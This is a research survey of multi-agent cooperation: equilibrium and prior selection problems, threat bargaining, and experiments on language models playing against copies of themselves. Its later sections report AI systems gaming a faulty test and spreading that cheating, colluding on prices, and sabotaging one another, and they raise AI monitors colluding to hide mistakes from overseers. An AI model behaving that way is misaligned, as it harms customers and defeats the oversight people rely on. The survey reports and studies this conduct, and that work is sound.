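*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between developers, in which each developer receives its agent's long-run payoff. This game has many equilibria, as the folk theorem would suggest. Two developers may each train a group of agents until those within each group treat one another fairly, yet the two groups may have settled on different equilibria. Clifton calls the difficulty of coordinating on one equilibrium the equilibrium selection problem.

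The two-pubs game is a simple example. Its payoffs are 3 or 2 for an evening together and 1 or 0 for an evening alone. Suppose both developers want their agents to take turns. The first developer's agents go to player 1's favourite pub on odd days and player 2's on even days, and the second developer's agents do the reverse.

| Who plays | Odd days | Even days | Average for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
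| Two agents from the first developer | Together in player 1's favourite | Together in player 2's favourite | 2.5 |
| Two agents from the second developer | Together in player 2's favourite | Together in player 1's favourite | 2.5 |
| Player 1 from the first, player 2 from the second | Each alone in its own favourite | Each alone in the other's favourite | 0.5 |

Every agent here follows an equilibrium strategy, and both developers have the same idea of fairness. But when agents from the two groups meet, each earns less than the 1 it could secure by always going to its favourite pub.

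Better learning would help, because an agent that kept adapting would notice that it was always alone. An infra-Bayesian learner would eventually earn at least about 1. Haggling might bring both players back to 2.5, but nobody has proved this.

### Different beliefs about a threat

Differences between priors could leave two bargaining learners defecting forever. In Clifton's example, an agent called Threatener demands resources from another called Target and threatens serious harm if Target refuses. Target doesn't know whether Threatener has committed to following through. Because their priors differ, Threatener ends up carrying out the threat, which hurts both agents.

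Suppose Target would lose 10 by paying and 50 if the threat were carried out. If Target thinks the threat is binding with probability p, it loses 50p on average by refusing, so it pays only if p is above 0.2. Threatener would also lose by carrying out the threat, so it binds itself only if it expects Target to pay.

| What Threatener thinks p is | What p really is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Target pays and loses 10 |
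| 0.1 | 0.1 | Threatener makes no threat |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Threatener makes no threat |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Target refuses and loses 50, and Threatener loses too |

Threatener carries out its threat only in the last row, where it overestimates how seriously Target will take the threat. This could not happen if both agents used the same prior and knew that they did, although Target might still have to pay.

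Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. Many priors may be reasonable, and an agent can learn little from observation about what others privately intend or have committed to. Experience may also come too late, because if the encounter is a trap, meaning that its harm is irreversible, neither agent can use what it learned.

### What developers could agree on

One reader replied to Clifton that both problems come from not knowing one's partner. If even one agent knows how the other works, the outcome should be fairly good. For example, a Threatener that knew the true p would never make a threat that it had to carry out. Developers who can coordinate their agents' priors could also tell the agents whom they are dealing with. Another reader answered that agents may know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate, and that developers may not be able to settle in advance every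 situation their agents could face. The grain-of-truth problem supports this answer, since two equally powerful learners usually cannot both have complete models of each other.

Clifton's proposals require different amounts of agreement between developers. Developers could build one agent together, or build separate agents with learning algorithms chosen to work well together. If both are too ambitious, they could agree only on rules for the most dangerous encounters, including a standard of fairness and a way to calculate shared probabilities from data that both agents have seen. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would not be enough, because Target could gain by reporting a low p.

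In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché prove that a prior agreement can work even if the agents don't yet know their environment. Two developers first agree on a welfare function, which scores outcomes for both sides together, for example by adding their payoffs. Their agents then divide time into blocks, and in each block an agent learns which policies maximise welfare and follows its part. If the other agent departed from the agreed algorithm in the previous block, the first agent instead learns how to punish it and does so for one block.

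Under the theorem, the agents converge to policies where no small change would increase welfare, and neither developer could gain by submitting a different algorithm. This requires that each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm, and that both see all moves and rewards. Punishment must also leave an offender worse off than cooperation would, and the effects of the starting position must fade over time, which excludes traps.

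Clifton and Riché note that a welfare function may still leave several best solutions, as with odd and even days in the pubs game. In their simulations, they added a rule for choosing one. They also dropped the assumption that agents can check each other's algorithms, and had each agent test the other's behaviour statistically. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate, but such an agent and an ordinary learner ended up defecting against each other.

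### Language models and their copies

Several recent experiments measure how language models treat copies of themselves or similar models. The results show how current systems behave when no theorem ensures cooperation. They do not test the theorems, which concern learners that keep adjusting to their rewards over a very long run. The models' weights do not change during play, and most of the games last from one round to a few dozen.

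In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. *CoopEval* also found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas.

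Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels.

Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept that accounts for similarity. A player that considers changing its move assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b. With the payoffs used so far, a player that switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects

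b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b,

which is no more than the 2 it already earns if b is at least one half. When b is 0, the concept is the same as Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, it treats the players as exact copies. Most of the models became more cooperative as similarity rose, as the concept predicts, but some of them also responded to worthless evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses.

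In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four copies of a model played each other. In every round, each copy received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. In half of the games, the experimenters told the models that they were playing against themselves, and in the other half only that they were playing against other AI agents. Each version ran for 50 games of 20 rounds each.

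Telling models that they faced copies of themselves raised some contributions and lowered others. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more per round when instructed to put collective welfare first. When instructed to maximise their own payoffs, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 Maverick gave less. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

Being alike can also make agents fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate but all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, greatly reducing their rewards.

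Copies may also fight if they have different goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without knowing at first about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

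### When cooperation is the danger

Cooperation between AI systems can be bad for people. If an overseer uses one system to check another, the two must not cooperate to hide mistakes. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still be bad for the overseer, because Pareto-efficiency counts only the players' payoffs. Even a player can lose out, as the third player does in the cake-splitting game. In Harmonia, the reasoning that leads advanced systems to avoid conflict might also lead them to cooperate when their overseers want them to act independently. Copies of the same system might need little communication to do this, since each could expect the other to reach the same decision.

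Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. Anthropic observed something like this in a simulated market where three to eight agents sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents colluded on prices at their customers' expense, even after Anthropic removed all direct communication between them.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers want agents to coordinate without colluding and to resist exploitation without starting needless conflicts, but that training for one of these goals can undermine another. Anderson also argues that testing agents one at a time is not enough, because a group may lack safety properties that each member has. Since copies of a model are likely to go wrong in the same situations, Anderson recommends monitoring each agent with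 a different model, preferably from a different family.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without planning to collude. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

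Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 such agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid set one agent to always cheat and 64 to always submit honest work. Among the rest, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12%.

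The habit did not always last. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. The habit also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate cheat successfully.
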